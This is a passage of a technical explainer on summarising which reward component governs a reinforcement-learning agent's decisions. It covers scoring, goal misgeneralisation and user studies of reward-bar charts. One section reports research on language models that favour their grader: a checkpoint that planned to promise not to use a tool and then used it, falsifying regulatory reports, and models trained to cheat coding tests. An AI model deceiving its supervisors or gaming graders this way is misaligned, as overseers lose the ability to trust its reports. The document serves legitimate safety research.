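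Short switches need a separate score. For example, if 100 flights each contain one planted short switch, and the method reports 120 short switches, of which 72 match a planted one to within five steps, then it has found 72% of the planted switches, but 40% of its reports are false. Reports at random times in 300-step flights would produce only about four matches, so the method is clearly detecting something. Accuracy per step would be a poor substitute for this score, because a method that missed a five-step switch but labelled every other step correctly would be 98% accurate on that flight.

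In their grid test with five planted reward changes, Shehab and colleagues also scored how well the recovered segments matched the true ones, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and averages 0 for random labels. The score rose from 0.39 with 200,000 trajectories to 0.73 with a million and 1.00 with eight million. The errors in their test were missed switches, but a phase summary may also contain false switches caused by near-ties.

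Sheng and colleagues also knew the switching rule of their simulated frustrated agent, but they showed the timing of switches for only one example. Their other tests scored predictions and recovered values. A method can predict actions well and still place switches a few steps off, because neighbouring steps often require the same action.

No published work appears to compare rules for combining component scores, such as mean share, median difference and decisions won, on agents with known switches. The timer agent would make this comparison fairly easy, because the engineer could vary the length of each planted switch and the size of the governing component's lead, then find the smallest switch that each rule detects. Planted switches are probably cleaner than learned ones, so the results would show what a method can detect under favourable conditions.

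### Repeating the analysis

Two agents trained from different random starting points may produce different summaries because they pursue different things, or because their component values contain different errors. To separate these causes, the engineer can first relearn the component values several times for one frozen policy, so that any disagreement between the summaries comes from errors in estimating those values. The engineer can then train several new agents to see how much the agents themselves vary.

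Suppose the position reward governs 78%, 74%, 81%, 76% and 41% of descent decisions in five agents. The mean of 70% describes none of them well, and the fifth agent needs its own summary. A claim about the agent that will fly should be based on measurements of that agent, even if the others are typical.

Two agents can behave alike for different reasons. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025), policies that visited the same states and chose the same actions still relied on different input features. If the summaries of two agents that fly alike disagree, the cause may therefore be a real difference between the agents rather than an error in the summaries.

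To repeat the test within one agent, the engineer reflects each recorded state from left to right, swaps the two side engines, and scores the decision again. In a symmetrical simulator, the same component should govern both versions by about the same margin. In the air-combat study, mirror-image regions gave different shares, possibly because of unbalanced training. Relearning the component values from equal amounts of data on both sides would help show whether the agent or the estimates are lopsided.

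A summary can be wrong even when repeats agree. For example, a purely potential-based shaping reward could have the largest value share in every agent and every mirror image, even though it cannot affect any choice.

### Is the governing component the agent's goal?

A component is named for where its reward came from in training, but the agent may not respond to the thing named. Suppose every pedestrian in the delivery vehicle's training wore a yellow vest. The safety value may have learned to respond to vests, and the vehicle would then pass every test above as long as pedestrians kept wearing them.

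The best-known experiments on this problem are in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the reward it was trained on. In the game CoinRun, the agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent generally ran past it to the end. The agent missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have if it could not see it, so it was not ignoring the coin entirely.

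They then compared the critic's predictions with and without a visible coin, using 950 images from different stages of levels. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic was supposed to predict coin rewards, but its predictions depended on signs that the level was ending.

The actor had learned something different from the critic. The researchers changed the end wall so that the agent could run through it. The critic gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stayed there. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept running to the right.

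CoinRun has only one reward component, so a phase summary would name the coin in every phase. It would correctly identify the source of the reward but be wrong about what both the critic and the actor were following. With several components, the value estimate for each could likewise track the wrong feature. Agents that take the action with the highest total Q-value have no separate actor that could differ from the critic, but their Q-values can still respond to the wrong feature.

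*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that an actor and critic with separate networks specialise in different kinds of information. An accurate account of the critic's predictions may therefore not describe the actor.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the CoinRun result and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere. An engineer can use the same idea to test a summary, by separating the object it names from whatever usually accompanies it. For the delivery vehicle, the engineer would simulate a pedestrian without a vest and a vest hanging on a post. Both the safety value and the vehicle's actions should respond to the pedestrian.

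A vehicle that fails may have the wrong goal or may just drive badly in unfamiliar scenes. To tell these apart, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also measured how well agents did on levels where the intended goal and the substitute led to the same behaviour, and how well they achieved the substitute. High scores on both but a low score on the intended goal suggest that an agent has the wrong goal. The researchers never used the substitute goal in training.

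### Language models and their graders

In reinforcement learning for language models, a grader scores the model's outputs. The model may learn to do what the developer wants or what it believes the grader rewards, and the two look the same whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader.

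They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and users who prefer the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the copies use the style f:

grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f − rate of f when the grader wants the opposite

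A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preferences over the users'. The two sets of preferences need to conflict because a model that learns only about the grader may infer that users want the same thing, and follow the grader's style to please them. The researchers put the beliefs into training documents because a model that reads them in a prompt may distrust them or recognise that it is being tested.

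The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. It uses 36 altered copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's gap over each of the other three grew during training. Gaps among those three changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any stated preference. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations, but results were mixed on the other two.

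Another experiment set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
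| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents. Most of the gap therefore arose because the copy that learned the grader rewards honesty became much more honest. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, perhaps because they drew attention to promises. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, also gave a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

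Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models for which the answer was known. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers blame weak training of that version, and point out that the original model already favoured the grader. That is plausible, but it means the known answer was less certain than in a test where a timer controls the switch.

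A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one coding style, the average grader gap was 86 points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original.

The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. A small gap is also hard to interpret, because the model may not have recalled the documents.

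The study does not split the reward into components or the task into phases, so the 87% does not show when in a task the grader's preference starts to govern the agent's behaviour. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an example, this happened before the promise. The late checkpoint reasoned that the tests had to pass, and planned to promise never to use the tool but use it anyway.

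## Presenting the summary to people

Readers can misunderstand even a correct summary. The closest evidence on how people would read one comes from user studies of reward bars, which are bar charts of the component values for a single decision. These studies test whether people can work out an agent's priorities, but not whether they notice when the governing component changes.

### A first test of reward bars

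In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) showed 124 people with no training in AI an agent playing a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which of four objects the agent would attack, then saw what it did. One group saw nothing else, while the others also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions. Only the group with both aids gave significantly better descriptions than the group with neither.

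The bars helped some people spot a kind of fault that drSARSA can cause. The agent had sometimes attacked friendly units at random during training, so its component values included large penalties for harming them even when it attacked an enemy. Only eight people pointed this out, and all of them had seen the bars.

Fifteen people mentioned that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, which is the closest these results come to showing that people noticed a switch. Ten of the 15 had seen saliency maps, with or without bars. About half of all participants saw the maps, so this is only weak evidence that maps help people notice changes.

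Extra information could also make predictions worse. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both aids predicted least accurately and the group with neither predicted most accurately.

### The Highway and Pacman studies

Septon and colleagues tested reward bars with 127 participants in Highway and 159 in Pacman, after screening. In Highway, a car drives among others on a multi-lane road and earns points for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-hand lane. The researchers trained four cars with different rewards for these actions. They also trained three Pacman agents, one that preferred normal pills, one that preferred power pills and one that preferred ghosts.

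Each participant saw eight moments per agent in Highway or five in Pacman. For half of the participants, HIGHLIGHTS chose the moments by importance. In Highway, importance was the gap in value between the best and worst actions. In Pacman, it was the gap between the best and second-best actions, because the game has redundant actions whose values are always low. The other participants saw moments sampled at random from the agent's play, so common situations appeared more often.

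Half of each group saw reward bars next to a still image of each moment. The other half saw a short video of the moment without bars. For each pair of reward components, participants then said which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent between them.

Reward bars significantly improved people's answers in both settings. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman, and only when people had no bars. When people had bars, their overall results did not differ significantly between important and random moments in either setting. According to *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), a later study of another type of explanation, the bars helped participants reach 60% of the maximum score.

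The results were less encouraging for agents with close priorities. The Fast and Furious car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The Blue Ghost agent had only slightly higher values for ghosts than for normal pills. The table shows the fraction of correct answers for each:

| What participants saw | Fast and Furious (Highway) | Blue Ghost (Pacman) |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS moments with bars | 0.55 | 0.31 |
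| Random moments with bars | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments only | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Random moments only | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Even with both aids, participants did no better for the Blue Ghost agent than random guessing among the three possible answers, which would be right a third of the time. For the car, the bars accounted for most of the improvement. It is uncertain whether adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars helped, because the 95% confidence intervals for 0.55 and 0.44 overlap widely. Septon and colleagues also picked this car as an example, although another car had the same 8-to-5 gap between its top two rewards.

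These results apply only partly to phase summaries. The agents used HRA values, so the bars may have misrepresented what the agents would go on to do. In Pacman, the researchers based the correct answers partly on the agents' Q-values, so a participant misled by a bar could still have been marked correct. The Pacman bars also showed only the chosen action, and participants in both settings gave one ranking per agent, not one per phase.

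### Accuracy and satisfaction

People's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor guide to how well they understand the agent. In Pacman, average satisfaction was between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7 for the groups that had bars, HIGHLIGHTS or both, and 4.93 for the group with neither. People with HIGHLIGHTS videos alone were about as satisfied as people with bars but gave less accurate answers. In Highway, satisfaction did not differ between the groups.

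Amitai and colleagues found a sharper conflict between people's accuracy and their rankings in a follow-up with three cars trained on the same rewards. Some participants saw reward bars, and some saw videos comparing what happened after the car's chosen action and after its second-best action. The fraction of correct answers was 0.31 with ordinary summary videos, 0.45 with bars, 0.42 with the comparison videos and 0.64 with both bars and comparison videos. A second study, in which 49 people tried all three aids, gave similar results. Yet 26 of the 49 ranked the combination last, and 28 ranked the comparison videos first. The researchers suspect that the combination demanded too much attention.

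The combination may have worked for a reason they do not discuss. People given only bars saw them for the chosen action alone, while people given both aids also saw bars for the alternative. Some of the improvement could therefore come from comparing component values between actions. A third group with bars for both actions and no video would test this.

A timeline of expected rewards did badly in a different test. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), Towers, Du and colleagues trained Ms. Pac-Man agents for four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life quickly. They asked 100 people to identify the goal from an explanation. People shown a chart and description of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps were right 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of that improvement came from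 the goal of losing a life, which people identified 50.5% of the time because it was the only one with negative rewards. Accuracy for the other three averaged about 30%.

Videos of similar moments from the agent's training did best, at 53.0%. The timeline received the lowest ratings for confidence, ease and understanding. It showed the size and timing of rewards but not their source, so participants had to work out which goal would produce such a pattern. A phase summary can avoid this problem by labelling each component, but a chart that seems obvious to an engineer may still mean little to other readers.

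### How to test whether readers notice switches

A study of phase summaries could borrow from existing designs. Shefin and colleagues asked people why an agent had chosen an action in a particular state, for example to reach its goal, avoid a risk or respond to an attack. Asking this about moments before and after a switch would show whether readers know that the reason changed. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes asking people to predict an agent's sub-goals and recording how long they take.

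*ASQ-IT* (2023) describes an experiment closer to a test with a planted switch. The researchers combined two trained agents into one faulty agent, then asked 13 people who had taken an AI course to investigate it. Participants either saw a fixed summary or searched for video clips by choosing conditions from menus. The fuller account of *ASQ-IT* by Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) reports that people who could search were better at finding the fault. The clips showed behaviour but not reward components, so participants could find a fault without learning which objective had caused it.

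To test a phase summary, the engineer could use agents that a timer switches from pursuing progress to pursuing safety, and show one group of readers a plot of average scores and another group a plot of individual episodes. Both groups would say whether each agent switches, when, and between which components. Some of the agents should pursue a steady mixture of progress and safety instead, because otherwise a reader who always reported a switch would get every answer to the first question right.

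### Four ways to display a summary

| Format | What readers can see | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked timeline | The order and timing of switches | Differences between episodes, if it shows an average |
| Region table | Which component governs each phase or region | The order of decisions, and short switches |
| Colour map | Borders between regions, and mirror-image differences | The order of decisions, and any component beyond the third |
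| Selected moments | The reasons for particular decisions | How common those decisions are |

A stacked timeline has time on the horizontal axis and gives each component a coloured band whose height is its share of the score. Shares have no sign, so the engineer can instead plot action differences above and below zero to show which components opposed the agent's choice.

To compare many episodes, the engineer can draw each one as a thin row, colour every step by its governing component, and sort the rows by switch time. In a plot 600 pixels wide, a five-step switch in a 300-step episode is ten pixels wide and easy to see. If the plot is shrunk to 100 pixels, the switch is less than two pixels wide and may disappear.

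The timeline's title and axis label should identify the quantity plotted. Kitware's *MIXTAPE*, an open-source tool for training and examining teams of agents, charts individual reward components through each episode next to a replay. Kitware says the charts show when agents prioritise reaching an objective over fighting enemies. But the tool appears to plot rewards received, which can misidentify the governing component, as with the taxi's detour for fuel. Kitware plans user studies but gives no results.

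*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, a 2025 conference chapter posted online in July 2026, comes closer to the form of a phase summary. Its agent steers an aircraft around a circular no-fly zone to a target. The chapter divides one flight into three phases:

| Steps | Inputs the chapter describes as important |
|---|---|
| 0–140 | Both the no-fly zone and the target |
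| 150–200 | Mainly the no-fly zone |
| 200–315 | Mainly the target |

The plots show saliency, ∂Q_max/∂s, which is how much the highest Q-value would change if an input changed slightly. They do not show rewards received or how reward components influenced choices, so they do not establish that the agent switched from safety to progress, although it looks that way. An input can change the highest Q-value without changing which action is best. The no-fly zone is also always in the same place, so the agent could not learn from experience how moving it would matter. The reward has separate terms for entering the zone and reaching the target, so the researchers could learn a value for each and compare actions at the same steps. They have not tested the plots with air traffic controllers.

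Region tables are compact and make agents easy to compare, but readers need to know what the numbers measure. Rajapakse and colleagues use a similar table with types of behaviour in place of regions. They group 20-step pieces of an agent's movement, leave out one group at a time, and train a new agent to imitate the rest. For a simulated running robot with equal weights on speed and saving energy, leaving out one group raised the speed return by 34% and lowered the energy return by 15%. Videos showed that this group consisted of small, slow hops. The table therefore shows how a behaviour affects the rewards a retrained agent receives, not how a reward influences the original agent's choices.

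A colour map suits tasks in which position largely determines the phase. Mixing red, green and blue, as in the air-combat maps, allows only three components, and colour-blind readers may be unable to tell red from green. Drawing a separate map for each component removes the three-component limit. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey, mentions heatmaps that show the Q-values of each subtask across the environment. These show expected rewards, not how much each subtask influences the agent's choices.

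Selected moments work best as a supplement. HIGHLIGHTS tends to select decisions where a wrong action would greatly reduce the expected reward, so it may leave out an uneventful phase. The engineer could show one typical decision from each phase, one from just before and one from just after each switch, and every type of exception, with a note of how often each occurs. Septon and colleagues recommend putting the bars on still images, since bars that change during a video are hard to read. The bars should cover both the chosen action and the alternative.

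No single format covers everything a reader needs. Together, a table of phases would show the main pattern, a timeline with one row per episode would show the switches between governing components, and a few selected moments would show the reasons for individual decisions.

### An example report

The following report describes an invented delivery vehicle that chooses the action with the highest total Q-value. All figures are invented.

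The vehicle usually prioritises progress on main roads and safety in side streets. Neither clearly governs how it stops at the customer's address.

The reward has three components: progress, safety and fuel. The engineer froze the vehicle's policy, learned a value for each component, and compared every chosen action with the second-best one. The governing component is the one with the largest weighted advantage. A decision is unclear if the top two advantages differ by less than the typical estimation error of 1 point.

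The engineer set the phase borders and thresholds using 100 simulated trips, then calculated these results from 200 others. Each percentage is an average over trips, and the ranges cover the middle 80% of trips.

| Phase | Progress | Safety | Fuel | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road, from the start to the turn-off | 78% (74% to 88%) | 11% | 5% | 6% |
| Side streets, from the turn-off to 50 metres from the address | 17% | 74% (60% to 87%) | 2% | 7% |
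| Stopping, over the last 50 metres | 39% | 44% (21% to 68%) | 2% | 15% |

In 186 trips, there is one lasting switch from progress to safety. It typically comes 12 steps before the turn-off, and in 80% of these trips it comes between 25 steps before and 3 steps after. So the vehicle usually starts to put safety first while still on the main road.

The other 14 trips are exceptions:

- In eight trips, all in heavy rain, safety governs from the start.
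- In four trips, progress governs again for more than 20 steps on a long, empty side street.
- In two trips, safety takes over when a plastic bag blows across the main road, and the vehicle never moves again. The side-street and stopping figures leave out these trips.

There are also 29 short switches to safety on main roads, across 25 trips. Each lasts two to seven steps and follows another vehicle cutting in. At each switch, safety's advantage exceeds that of progress by at least 3 points in two separately trained sets of component values.

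The summary passed three tests:

- **Prediction.** In 100 further trips, the components favoured different actions in 4,200 main-road and side-street decisions. The summary predicted 76% of the vehicle's choices, compared with 52% for a summary that named progress throughout.
- **Removal.** Removing progress from the sum changed 46% of actions on main roads and 12% in side streets. Removing safety changed 9% and 51%.
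- **Relearning.** Learning the component values five more times changed no percentage in the table by more than 3 points.

In a test with planted switches, the method placed 91 of 100 lasting switches within five steps of the correct time. It found 34 of 50 switches that lasted five steps, but only 14 of 50 that lasted three, so the vehicle probably makes more short switches than the 29 listed.

The engineer also trained three new vehicles on the same rewards. Two had similar summaries, but the fuel reward governed the third on main roads, so these results apply only to the vehicle tested.

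The summary failed the test in which the engineer removed the yellow vests that pedestrians wore in training. Safety governed only 49% of side-street decisions instead of 74%. The safety value therefore depends partly on the vests, and the vehicle should not drive near real pedestrians until the engineer has retrained and retested it.
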